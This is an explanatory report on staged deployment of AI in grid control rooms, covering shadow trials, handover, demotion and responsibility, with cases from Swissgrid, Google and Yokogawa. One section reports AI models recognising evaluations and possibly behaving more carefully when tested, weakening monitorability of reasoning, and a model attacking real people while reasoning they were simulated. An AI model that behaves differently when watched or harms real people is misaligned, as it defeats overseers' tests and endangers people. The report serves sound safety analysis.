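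A twin must also represent uncertainty accurately. Controllers don't know exactly how strong the wind is or how fast a pilot will climb, so Bluebird's twin produces a range of possible flight paths. Keane and colleagues propose checking how often the real path falls within the predicted range. If a range that should contain 95% of flights contains only 80%, the AI will appear to keep aircraft safely apart in cases where it might not.

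An accuracy figure is of little help without a definition. In May 2026 Bryan Bedford, the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration, said that three suppliers had built digital twins that represent how American airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). The suppliers built the twins to predict traffic flows and improve schedules, and 96% might be enough for that. But if the figure meant that a grid twin predicted the wrong result for 4% of decisions, the twin would make about 1,400 errors over a year of decisions, in a trial meant to rule out more than three failures.

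Small, systematic errors in the twin can also make the AI look better than the operator. Suppose a twin underestimates the load on every line by 3%. The operator's action leaves a real line at 1,000 megawatts. The AI proposes the same action, but the twin predicts 970 megawatts, so the AI appears to have found a better remedy. The company can avoid this by simulating both actions and comparing the results. Before that, it should check the twin against what happened after the operator's action.

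Engineers can check the twin's predictions this way only for the kinds of action operators take. Even if the twin correctly predicts the effects of shifting generation on 300 occasions, engineers may still know little about how well it predicts the effects of an unusual switching sequence. The twin also has to predict how other people and machines will behave. On 28 April 2025 the grid needed more reactive power control than Spanish generators were providing, so a twin that assumed they were providing enough would have made many actions look safer than they were.

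And a twin that shared the AI's outdated record of Line B would approve the decision that caused our blackout.

### Supervision, takeover and the live connection

During a shadow trial the operator does the whole job herself. She knows the state of the grid because she has been managing it all day, and she stays in practice. Once the AI takes over, she supervises it instead, which experiments suggest people find much harder. The company can't assume that an operator who made better decisions than the AI during the trial will also catch its bad decisions afterwards.

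Shadow operation also leaves the takeover untested. The operator keeps control throughout the trial, so she never has to take it back with little warning. Nor does the trial test whether the stop button leaves the grid in a sensible state or whether the fallback starts in time.

TCAS shows how much can depend on how people respond to a system's advice. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. One crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died. TCAS had been in service for years by then, so the accident does not show that the 1982 trial failed. But a trial with a hidden display could not have produced such a conflict, because neither the crews nor the controllers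 had any TCAS advice to follow or ignore.

Live operation also adds feedback from the AI's own actions. A breaker may fail to open when the AI sends the command. Neighbouring companies may learn to expect the AI's actions and change their own. Equipment that the AI switches 30 times a day may wear out faster than the designers assumed. Later, engineers may retrain the AI on data that its own decisions have shaped.

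Cannon said of Bluebird's data link that "there's no way in", which is a great advantage for security. A company that moves from shadow to closed-loop operation has to build a way in, and a clean shadow trial is no evidence that attackers can't use it.

### When the AI can tell that it is a trial

A small neural network that turns voltages into a switching action normally receives the same inputs whether or not anyone will carry out the action. An agent based on a large language model may be able to detect whether its actions are being carried out, because it can read instructions and error messages and check whether a breaker it ordered open ten minutes ago is still closed.

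In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from its pre-release tests of advanced models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

Every calculation above assumes that the AI decides the same way during the trial and afterwards. Suppose an agent recognises the trial in 90% of its 35,040 decisions and is more careful when it does. Only the other 3,504 decisions show how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real. If those contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 3,504, or about 0.09%, which allows for up to 30 failures in a year of live operation instead of three. If the agent recognises the trial every time, the company has no direct evidence about its live behaviour.

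However, the 96% doesn't measure whether considering the possibility of a test changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's own audit comes closer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside Mythos 5.2 linked an awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. A grid company would need to know how those choices changed, but cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the change.

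OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. A grid company could likewise use a shadow trial to choose between two agents, but it would be much less sure how often the chosen agent would fail.

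Making the trial more convincing is difficult. The company could connect the agent to a digital twin, so that the simulated breaker opens when the agent orders it to. OpenAI does something similar when it replays real tasks with simulated tool responses, but it finds that small inconsistencies can still reveal the simulation. It also expects models to get better at detecting these inconsistencies.

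Reviewers could check what the agent writes while it works for signs that it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a second AI reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. But in the technical report behind that piece, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make such review possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. If the agent's writing never mentions a test, that is therefore weak evidence that it believed the situation was real.

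A more useful approach is for engineers to give the agent the same overload twice, once with a note that its commands will only be recorded and once without, and compare its choices over several hundred cases. If the choices match, the shadow results deserve more weight, though the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

An agent can also make the reverse mistake and treat real equipment as part of a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, the Anthropic model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would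 harm real people.

A control-room agent that has spent a year issuing commands with no effect might have good reason to believe its situation is still simulated when the company connects it to the breakers. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. In a shadow trial, a proposal to black out a district therefore counts as a failure, even if the agent wrote in its notes that nobody would carry it out.

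## Staged deployment and the transfer of responsibility

After a shadow trial, a company can give the AI a little authority, see how it performs, and then decide whether to give it more. Before each step, the AI, the equipment and the operators must pass a stage gate, a condition the company wrote down in advance.

### Six stages and who answers at each

The table applies the usual stages to an AI that relieves overloaded lines.

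| Stage | What the AI may do | What the operator must be able to see and do | Gate for entering the stage | Who should answer for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Act on a model of the grid | Suggest hard test cases and question the AI's choices | The company has defined the task and what counts as a failure | The supplier, which has to fix it |
| Shadow operation | Read live data and record proposals | Run the grid as before | The AI copes with simulated storms, broken equipment and false data | The supplier; the operator and company still answer for the grid |
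| Advice | Recommend actions | See several options and their assumptions, and refuse freely | Reviewers find no dangerous proposals in the shadow record | The company, or the operator if she skipped a check she had time for |
| Action after approval | Carry out what the operator approves | See the exact commands and the deadline, and cancel them | Operators catch planted errors in a simulator at a realistic workload | The same as for advice |
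| Closed loop, narrow limits | Take small, listed actions alone | See the next action, stop it and start the fallback | Separate checks, the fallback and the handover have worked in live tests | The company, unless the operator ignored a clear warning |
| Closed loop, wider limits | Take larger or more varied actions | Also tighten any limit immediately | The AI has worked safely within the narrow limits, including in difficult conditions | The company, especially the managers who widened the limits |

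The supplier is also responsible at every stage for defects it should have found and warnings it failed to pass on. The operator's responsibility shrinks as the AI gains authority. While the AI only advises, she makes each decision and can fairly be held responsible for accepting a recommendation she had the time and information to check. In closed-loop operation, she no longer makes those decisions because the company has given them to the AI.

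If an operator has 15 seconds for each proposal during the approval stage, she can't check it properly, but the log will still record that she approved it. In that case, the company might do better to skip the stage and let the AI take a few harmless actions on its own.

For our overloaded line, narrow limits might let the AI shift up to 100 megawatts between two power stations in calm weather, but not operate breakers. A 100-megawatt shift changes the load on the line by only 30 megawatts, so the operator would have time to respond to a mistake. Under those limits, the AI couldn't have cut off the town, but it also couldn't have cleared the overload, which required a shift of 267 megawatts. The company would have to accept that limitation for a while.

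### What makes a good gate

Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a case description from the European electricity industry's association, covers a control-room assistant that moves from shadow operation through an assisted pilot to commercial rollout in about 12 months. It gives a timetable but doesn't say what result would stop the project. It reports that operators accepted 70–85% of recommendations, which could mean that most of the advice was good or that operators had stopped checking it. The reasons for the rejections would be more useful, since rejecting a recommendation because it was slightly inconvenient is very different from rejecting it because following it would have overloaded a line.

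Aviation offers a better model. Airliners with two engines once had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport in case one failed. From 1985, US regulators allowed up to 120 minutes if the engines had no more than about one shutdown per 20,000 engine hours. They later allowed 180 minutes for engines with no more than about one per 50,000. Anyone could see whether an aircraft qualified, and an airline whose engines became less reliable could lose the permission.

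A grid company can't copy this exactly, because a fleet of aircraft accumulates far more engine hours than one AI encounters emergencies. But the company can still set its numerical criteria before a stage begins and let someone who gains nothing from advancing decide whether to move to the next one.

CISA and its partners advise companies to begin with quick, simple tests on separate equipment, then use more realistic test systems that include real hardware. They advise moving the AI to the live system only after enough of this testing, and then to test it further.

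### Autonomy levels in aviation and nuclear power

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels, each with two parts. It set these out in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses four levels, plus a level zero for no AI, in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023). The two scales match only approximately:

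| Division of work | EASA | US nuclear regulator |
|---|---|---|
| AI gathers or analyses information | 1A | 1, "insight" |
| AI supports a decision that a person makes | 1B | 1 or 2 |
| A person directs the decision and AI carries it out | 2A | 2, "collaboration" |
| AI decides and acts while a person supervises | 2B | 3, "operation" |
| AI decides and acts, and a person steps in after an alert | 3A | 3 or 4 |
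| AI decides and acts without supervision | 3B | 4, "fully autonomous" |

EASA's scale is more useful for a control room because it distinguishes between watching an AI and waiting for it to raise an alarm. A company may describe its system as 2B, meaning that an operator supervises every action. But if she is usually busy and looks only when an alarm sounds, the system works like 3A.

EASA's guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, and so does the formal proposal for AI standards that it published in November 2025. A company that wanted to run AI at level 3 would therefore have no detailed guidance on how to do it safely. The nuclear levels are even looser. The Commission calls them notional, and they don't grant permission for anything. It uses them for planning, on the reasoning that more autonomy may need more scrutiny.

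Neither scale measures how much damage an error can do. An AI that adjusts the heating in a plant's offices and one that adjusts the reactor could both be at level 3. In a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators consider the consequences of a failure as well as the degree of autonomy. A grid company should do the same, since a closed-loop AI with a minor task can be safer than an advisory one that recommends disconnecting cities.

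### How Swissgrid automated its balancing

Swissgrid provides the best-documented case of a grid company moving from advice to closed-loop operation. The company has to buy control energy whenever Swiss production and consumption depart from their schedules. Loser (2026), in *Active Balancing Meeting*, describes the choice between secondary control energy, which responds automatically within seconds, and tertiary control energy, which is usually cheaper but which someone has to order ahead of time for periods of 15 minutes. If Swissgrid orders too little tertiary energy, the expensive secondary energy has to fill the gap, and if it orders too much, it creates an imbalance in the other direction.

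Swissgrid's AI, the Optimizer, forecasts the imbalance up to two hours ahead and chooses what to buy. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the company's own account, Steiner says the idea came from several master's theses. Operators had been doing this work for decades, and they were sceptical of the prototype and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time.

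Swissgrid then brought interns into the control room, and they helped raise the tool's usage rate. The teams decided to "simply give it a try" and shared the goal of making usage as high as possible. Between January and May 2025, they turned the advisory tool into an automatic one. It now activates control energy by itself, but only "up to a certain threshold" (Swissgrid, 2026). Operators regularly check and classify what it has done.

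There is a reasonable case for the interns, since nobody can learn much from a tool that nobody uses, and if operators avoided it because it was laborious, extra staff removed that obstacle. But a high usage rate is a poor reason to give an AI more authority, because it measures whether people follow the advice, not whether the advice is good. A usage target may even discourage the refusals that would reveal a problem. Swissgrid doesn't say what happened when an experienced operator disagreed with a recommendation that an intern wanted to use.

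The dates and most of the results come from Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a presentation to electricity traders and suppliers:

| Step | Date | Evidence that Swissgrid has published |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the proof of concept | November 2023 | The theses had identified potential |
| Advisory tool goes live | May 2024 | Operators rarely used it; no error or rejection rates |
| Work begins on automation | January 2025 | A goal of high usage; no stated gate |
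| Closed-loop operation | May 2025 | Accuracy and cost figures from after the launch |

After the launch, the AI carried out 96% of activations. The average error in forecasting the imbalance fell from 81 to 51 megawatts, and projected annual costs fell from €256 million to €198 million. But Swissgrid also reported that counter-activations, in which it has to buy energy in one direction to correct an earlier purchase in the other, rose by about 10%. The company considers this drawback acceptable because it now uses less secondary energy.

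The size of the saving is less certain. At €58 million a year, the system would have saved about €36 million over the seven or eight months it ran in 2025, but Swissgrid reports an actual saving of around €20 million for the year. The two figures may use different baselines. Activations of secondary energy fell by 22% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same period of 2025, but Swissgrid (2026) attributes only part of that fall to the AI. Traders and suppliers had also become better at forecasting solar power.

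None of these numbers measures oversight. Swissgrid doesn't appear to have published how often operators stop the AI, how quickly they notice a bad purchase, or how high the threshold is.

Still, balancing energy is a sensible task to automate early. If the AI orders 50 megawatts too little, secondary control makes up the difference within seconds, and the error mainly costs money. The dangerous errors are those large enough to use up the secondary reserve, and a threshold on the AI's purchases helps prevent them.

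### When the market changed

On 1 January 2026 Switzerland introduced new imbalance prices that reward traders and suppliers whose own deviations help to balance the country as a whole. Two months earlier, Swissgrid had warned that it expected "fundamental challenges" for the AI. The forecasting model needed two years of past data, all of it from a period when traders had no such incentive.

Suppose the country is 100 megawatts short. The AI orders 100 megawatts, while traders who have noticed the same shortage supply another 80. The country now has 80 megawatts too much, although the AI and the traders all acted sensibly.

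Under the new prices, demand for balancing energy fell by about 40% compared with 2024 and 2025, according to Loser, and very large imbalances became rare. But the remaining imbalance was harder to predict. It switched between shortage and surplus 23.5 times a day, up from 19.7. Its autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before, fell from 0.85 to 0.72.

Swissgrid's engineers responded with software that automatically selects the most accurate forecasting model, models focused on recent patterns, and purchases that take uncertainty into account. The company had also planned dashboards, joint training and direct channels for feedback from operators. In its presentations, the company doesn't mention the other obvious precaution of lowering the AI's threshold for the first weeks of January and raising it again once the new models had proved reliable.

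The AI also depended on poor data. Every quarter of an hour it receives market participants' declared positions, but participants often reported their internal trades late or not at all. Egli (2026), in *Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026*, says this distorted the overall picture. Changes in these positions added up to more than 150 megawatts every week. From 23 June 2026, almost six months after the new prices took effect, data from the power exchange would override missing or conflicting reports. An operator checking the AI's purchases could not easily have noticed this problem, because the purchases would have looked reasonable given the data.

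Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* page still refers to the tool's "successful practical use as a pilot application", but says the company is expanding it into a family of products for further automation. Swissgrid's job advertisement *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026) says the system has moved past the proof-of-concept phase and that engineers release new features in short cycles. Each new module will need its own gates, and so will the combination, because modules that work well separately may interfere with each other.

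### Google's data centres and a Japanese chemical plant

Google introduced AI control of its data centre cooling in similar stages. From 2016, an AI recommended settings and managers decided whether to use them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, August 2018) announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly.

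Their reason resembles Swissgrid's. MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube* quotes them as saying that following the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision". Both companies removed the person from each decision partly because that person had too much work to do. That is a good reason to want automation, but it isn't evidence that the automation is safe.

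Google has published more about its safeguards than Swissgrid has. Its cooling AI reads thousands of sensors every five minutes (Heat Pumping Technologies, *Google puts cooling under AI control*, 2018). Software checks each proposed action against limits the operators have set, and the data centre's own control system then checks the instruction again. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional automation takes over.

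Google said that direct control saved about 30% on average after some months, up from 12% at the start. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 40%, but Google said it had deliberately kept the AI within a narrower range for safety, even though this reduced the savings. It appears to have published little about the system's performance since then. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials of similar technology by a Google and DeepMind team in two commercial buildings. The savings were about 9% and 13%, much less than in the data centres, so results in Google's own buildings were only a rough guide to results in other people's.

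Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, introduced AI at a chemical plant in stages. It first trained the AI in a simulator and tested it on past data. In early 2022 the AI ran part of a distillation column for 35 days, adjusting valves that operators had previously set by hand. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023, after about another year of operation. Yokogawa reported that the system used about 40% less steam than manual control. By late 2025 Yokogawa had also installed several AI agents at a large gas plant run by Aramco in Saudi Arabia.

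The ENEOS case has a clearer trial period than Swissgrid's, and the plant kept its conventional safety equipment. But the public evidence is again mainly about savings, and it comes from the company that sells the software. It doesn't show how often operators had to take over, or whether they could still run the column well by hand after a year of not doing so.

### Handing control back

Every stage needs a way back to the previous one, and the company should write down what triggers the return. Suitable triggers include missing data, a disagreement between the AI and an independent measurement, several rejected proposals in a row, and conditions the company has not tested. The operator should also be able to take over when something looks wrong to her, without having to prove it. Where an AI changes the control logic, CISA recommends using thresholds, separate sensors or changes in the plant's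 state to bring a person into the decision.

The warning has to come early enough for the operator to catch up and act. In our example, the line will sag into the trees in 20 minutes, and she needs about 15 of them to prevent it. If she has been supervising the AI all day instead of running the grid, she might need the other five to catch up. If the AI tries its own remedies for ten minutes before handing over, she has too little time left. Conventional automation should therefore hold the grid steady until she is ready.

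A sudden handover is especially dangerous when the fault that stopped the automation also misleads the operator. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand with the same unreliable readings. They lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. If a grid AI hands over control because its measurements conflict, the operator will have to work with the same conflicting measurements.

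Air traffic controllers have a good procedure for handing over a position, in which both controllers always know who is in charge. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules, the incoming controller first studies the position. The outgoing controller then briefs her from a checklist, and she asks questions until she is satisfied. She states that she has taken responsibility, and her colleague checks that they have missed nothing.

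A control room could adapt this for AI with a screen that lists the actions in progress, the actions the AI had planned, and any unusual equipment. The fallback would keep control until the operator confirmed that she had taken over, and silence wouldn't count as confirmation. A clear handover matters even more if the software can change the division of work by itself. The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues includes a function that selects how the person and the AI interact, and an operator who misses such a change may wait for the AI to act while the AI waits for her.

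Unlike an AI, a departing colleague can remember something that isn't on the checklist, such as a phone call from a repair crew. The AI's briefing would also have repeated its mistake about Line B, so the briefing should take equipment status from a separate source.

### Practising without the AI

Operators also need regular practice if they are to take back control of the grid. An operator who used to relieve an overload on each of her 180 shifts a year relieves fewer than two a year once an AI handles the rest. If the company switches the AI off for one shift in ten, she relieves about 18 more.

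Running a tenth of all shifts by hand would give up about €6 million of Swissgrid's projected saving of €58 million a year, assuming the savings are spread evenly. Operators can do much of the practice in a simulator, which is cheaper and allows rarer emergencies. But if Swissgrid chose live manual shifts at random, it could also compare shifts with and without the AI under similar prices and weather. This would help separate the AI's effect from that of better solar forecasts, because Swissgrid's current year-on-year comparisons can't distinguish the two.

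The company would have to leave out shifts when a storm or a major outage made manual operation too risky, so the comparison would not measure the AI's value in those conditions.

### Demotion after an incident or an update

Taking authority away from an AI should be easier than granting it. An operator should be able to move the system down a stage immediately, for example from closed-loop operation to advice, but only people outside the shift should be able to move it back up, after they have reviewed it. After an incident, the AI should stay at the lower stage until investigators know the cause. If they never find it, the company should treat the AI as untested in the conditions where it failed.

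After our town's blackout, engineers would probably trace the cause to the outdated record of Line B. They could fix that record in five minutes, but the failure also showed that the AI's model could differ from the maintenance schedule without anyone noticing. Before restoring closed-loop operation, the company should find out how many other records were wrong and make the safety check use separate data.

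Updates are harder to judge because nothing has gone wrong yet. A new version may be better on average and still fail in cases that the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old AI fails in 10 of 1,000 test cases and the new one fails in 6. If the old AI handled 4 of those 6 correctly, operators who have learned its weaknesses won't be watching for the 4 new failures.

How far a system goes back through the stages can depend on what changed. A new colour on the display doesn't require another shadow trial. A model retrained on recent data might repeat the simulated tests and run in shadow for a few weeks while the old version stays in use. A different kind of model should go back to the beginning, because little of the evidence for the old one applies to it. CISA advises companies to test refined models in simulation before deploying them, and to keep a known good state that they can restore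 from a backup.

Swissgrid's automatic selection of models complicates this, because the model in charge can change without anyone deciding to change it. Since a new trial for each change would be impractical, a company could test every model on the list and the selection software, including what the software does when all the models are wrong. Adding a model to the list would then count as an update. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that keep learning. Changes that the supplier planned and documented at the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

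Some changes act like an update even though the software stays the same. A new power station, a new neighbour with its own AI or, as in Switzerland, a new pricing rule can make old evidence unreliable. The Swiss change had a known date, so a gate could have been ready for it.

### Does success at one stage predict the next?

A good record in the advice stage may be partly due to the operators. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them dangerous, and operators refuse 27 of those, so that three dangerous actions reach the grid. A company that looks only at results might conclude that the AI makes three serious errors in 1,000, when all 30 would reach the grid in closed-loop operation. The company has to count the refused recommendations too.

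Widening an AI system's limits raises a related problem, because its record comes only from actions within the narrower ones. Safely shifting 100 megawatts 300 times is fairly good evidence about the next 100-megawatt shift, but weaker evidence about a 500-megawatt shift, which may overload lines that the smaller shifts never affected. It is hardly any evidence about switching breakers.

A company will also find it easier to widen an AI's authority than to withdraw it. Once the AI works alone, the company may reassign some of the staff who did the work, and the savings become part of next year's budget. By Swissgrid's projection, returning to manual operation for three months would cost about €14.5 million. Swissgrid passes the cost of control energy on to traders and suppliers, so they would pay most of this and would presumably object. The benefit of withdrawing authority is avoiding an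 accident that might never have happened, so no manager can show afterwards that the decision prevented one. As the operators' skills fade, manual operation also becomes riskier, which gives the company a credible argument for keeping an AI it has begun to doubt.

One remedy is for the AI's authority to expire every 12 months unless the company renews it. Someone would then have to justify keeping it, whereas now anyone who wants to remove it usually has to argue against colleagues who like the savings. Renewal can become a formality too, so it should require a recent test in which operators ran the grid without the AI.

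### Moving responsibility along with control

Control often moves to the AI while the operator's job description stays the same. Swissgrid says its operators "maintain an overview" of a system that carries out 96% of activations. That may be a good role, but the phrase leaves unclear whether an operator would answer for a bad purchase made at 3 a.m. that she first saw when she checked the results. If she would, the company has given her decisions to the AI and left her as the moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for them.

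At each gate, the company could rewrite the operator's duties along with the AI's permissions. When an AI starts to buy energy alone, the operator might no longer answer for individual purchases below a set threshold. She would still have to respond to certain alarms within a stated time, take over when the procedure requires it and report anything odd. A named manager would answer for the threshold, and a named engineering role for the data and the model.

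Responsibility should rest with a role as well as a named person, because people leave. Swissgrid's job advertisement makes an engineer responsible for the performance of an algorithm, including the "real-world gains and losses" it produces, but offers a limited-term contract, so a rare failure could easily happen after the engineer has left. The advertisement also ties responsibility to money, and an engineer judged on savings may be the wrong person to decide whether to widen the AI's limits.

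When a company buys its AI, the contract has to change at each gate. A vendor that sold an advisory tool might reasonably refuse responsibility for what happens when the customer connects it to the breakers. Swissgrid built its own system, so it can't share the blame with a vendor, but it can change the system without asking anyone. Its electricity traders and suppliers can't change the system, although they pay for its mistakes.

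### Why stages are still worth having

These objections show that a company can move through the stages without becoming any safer, but the alternatives are worse. A company that goes straight from the laboratory to full control exposes the whole grid to the AI's first mistakes. Suppose a company keeps 400 megawatts of automatic reserve and limits the AI to purchases of 100 megawatts at a time. One badly wrong purchase then leaves at least 300 megawatts for other problems, whereas without the limit it could use up the whole reserve.

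Live operation also produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot. Swissgrid learned from live operation how often traders reported their positions late, how they responded to the new prices, and that their behaviour could make a bad situation worse, even using the full secondary reserve. A simulator would have shown these things only if its designers had known to include them. A shadow trial could have revealed the late reports, but not how traders would react to the AI's purchases.

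This reply is strongest for tasks in which errors are frequent, small and easy to reverse, because a company can learn from them without serious harm. It is weakest for rare emergencies. Swissgrid can use 50 poor purchases of balancing energy to improve the next version of an AI, but blackouts are too rare, and failed attempts to restart the grid too harmful, for it to improve a restart system the same way. An AI for that task could spend years in the narrow stages without giving anyone a good reason to expand its role.
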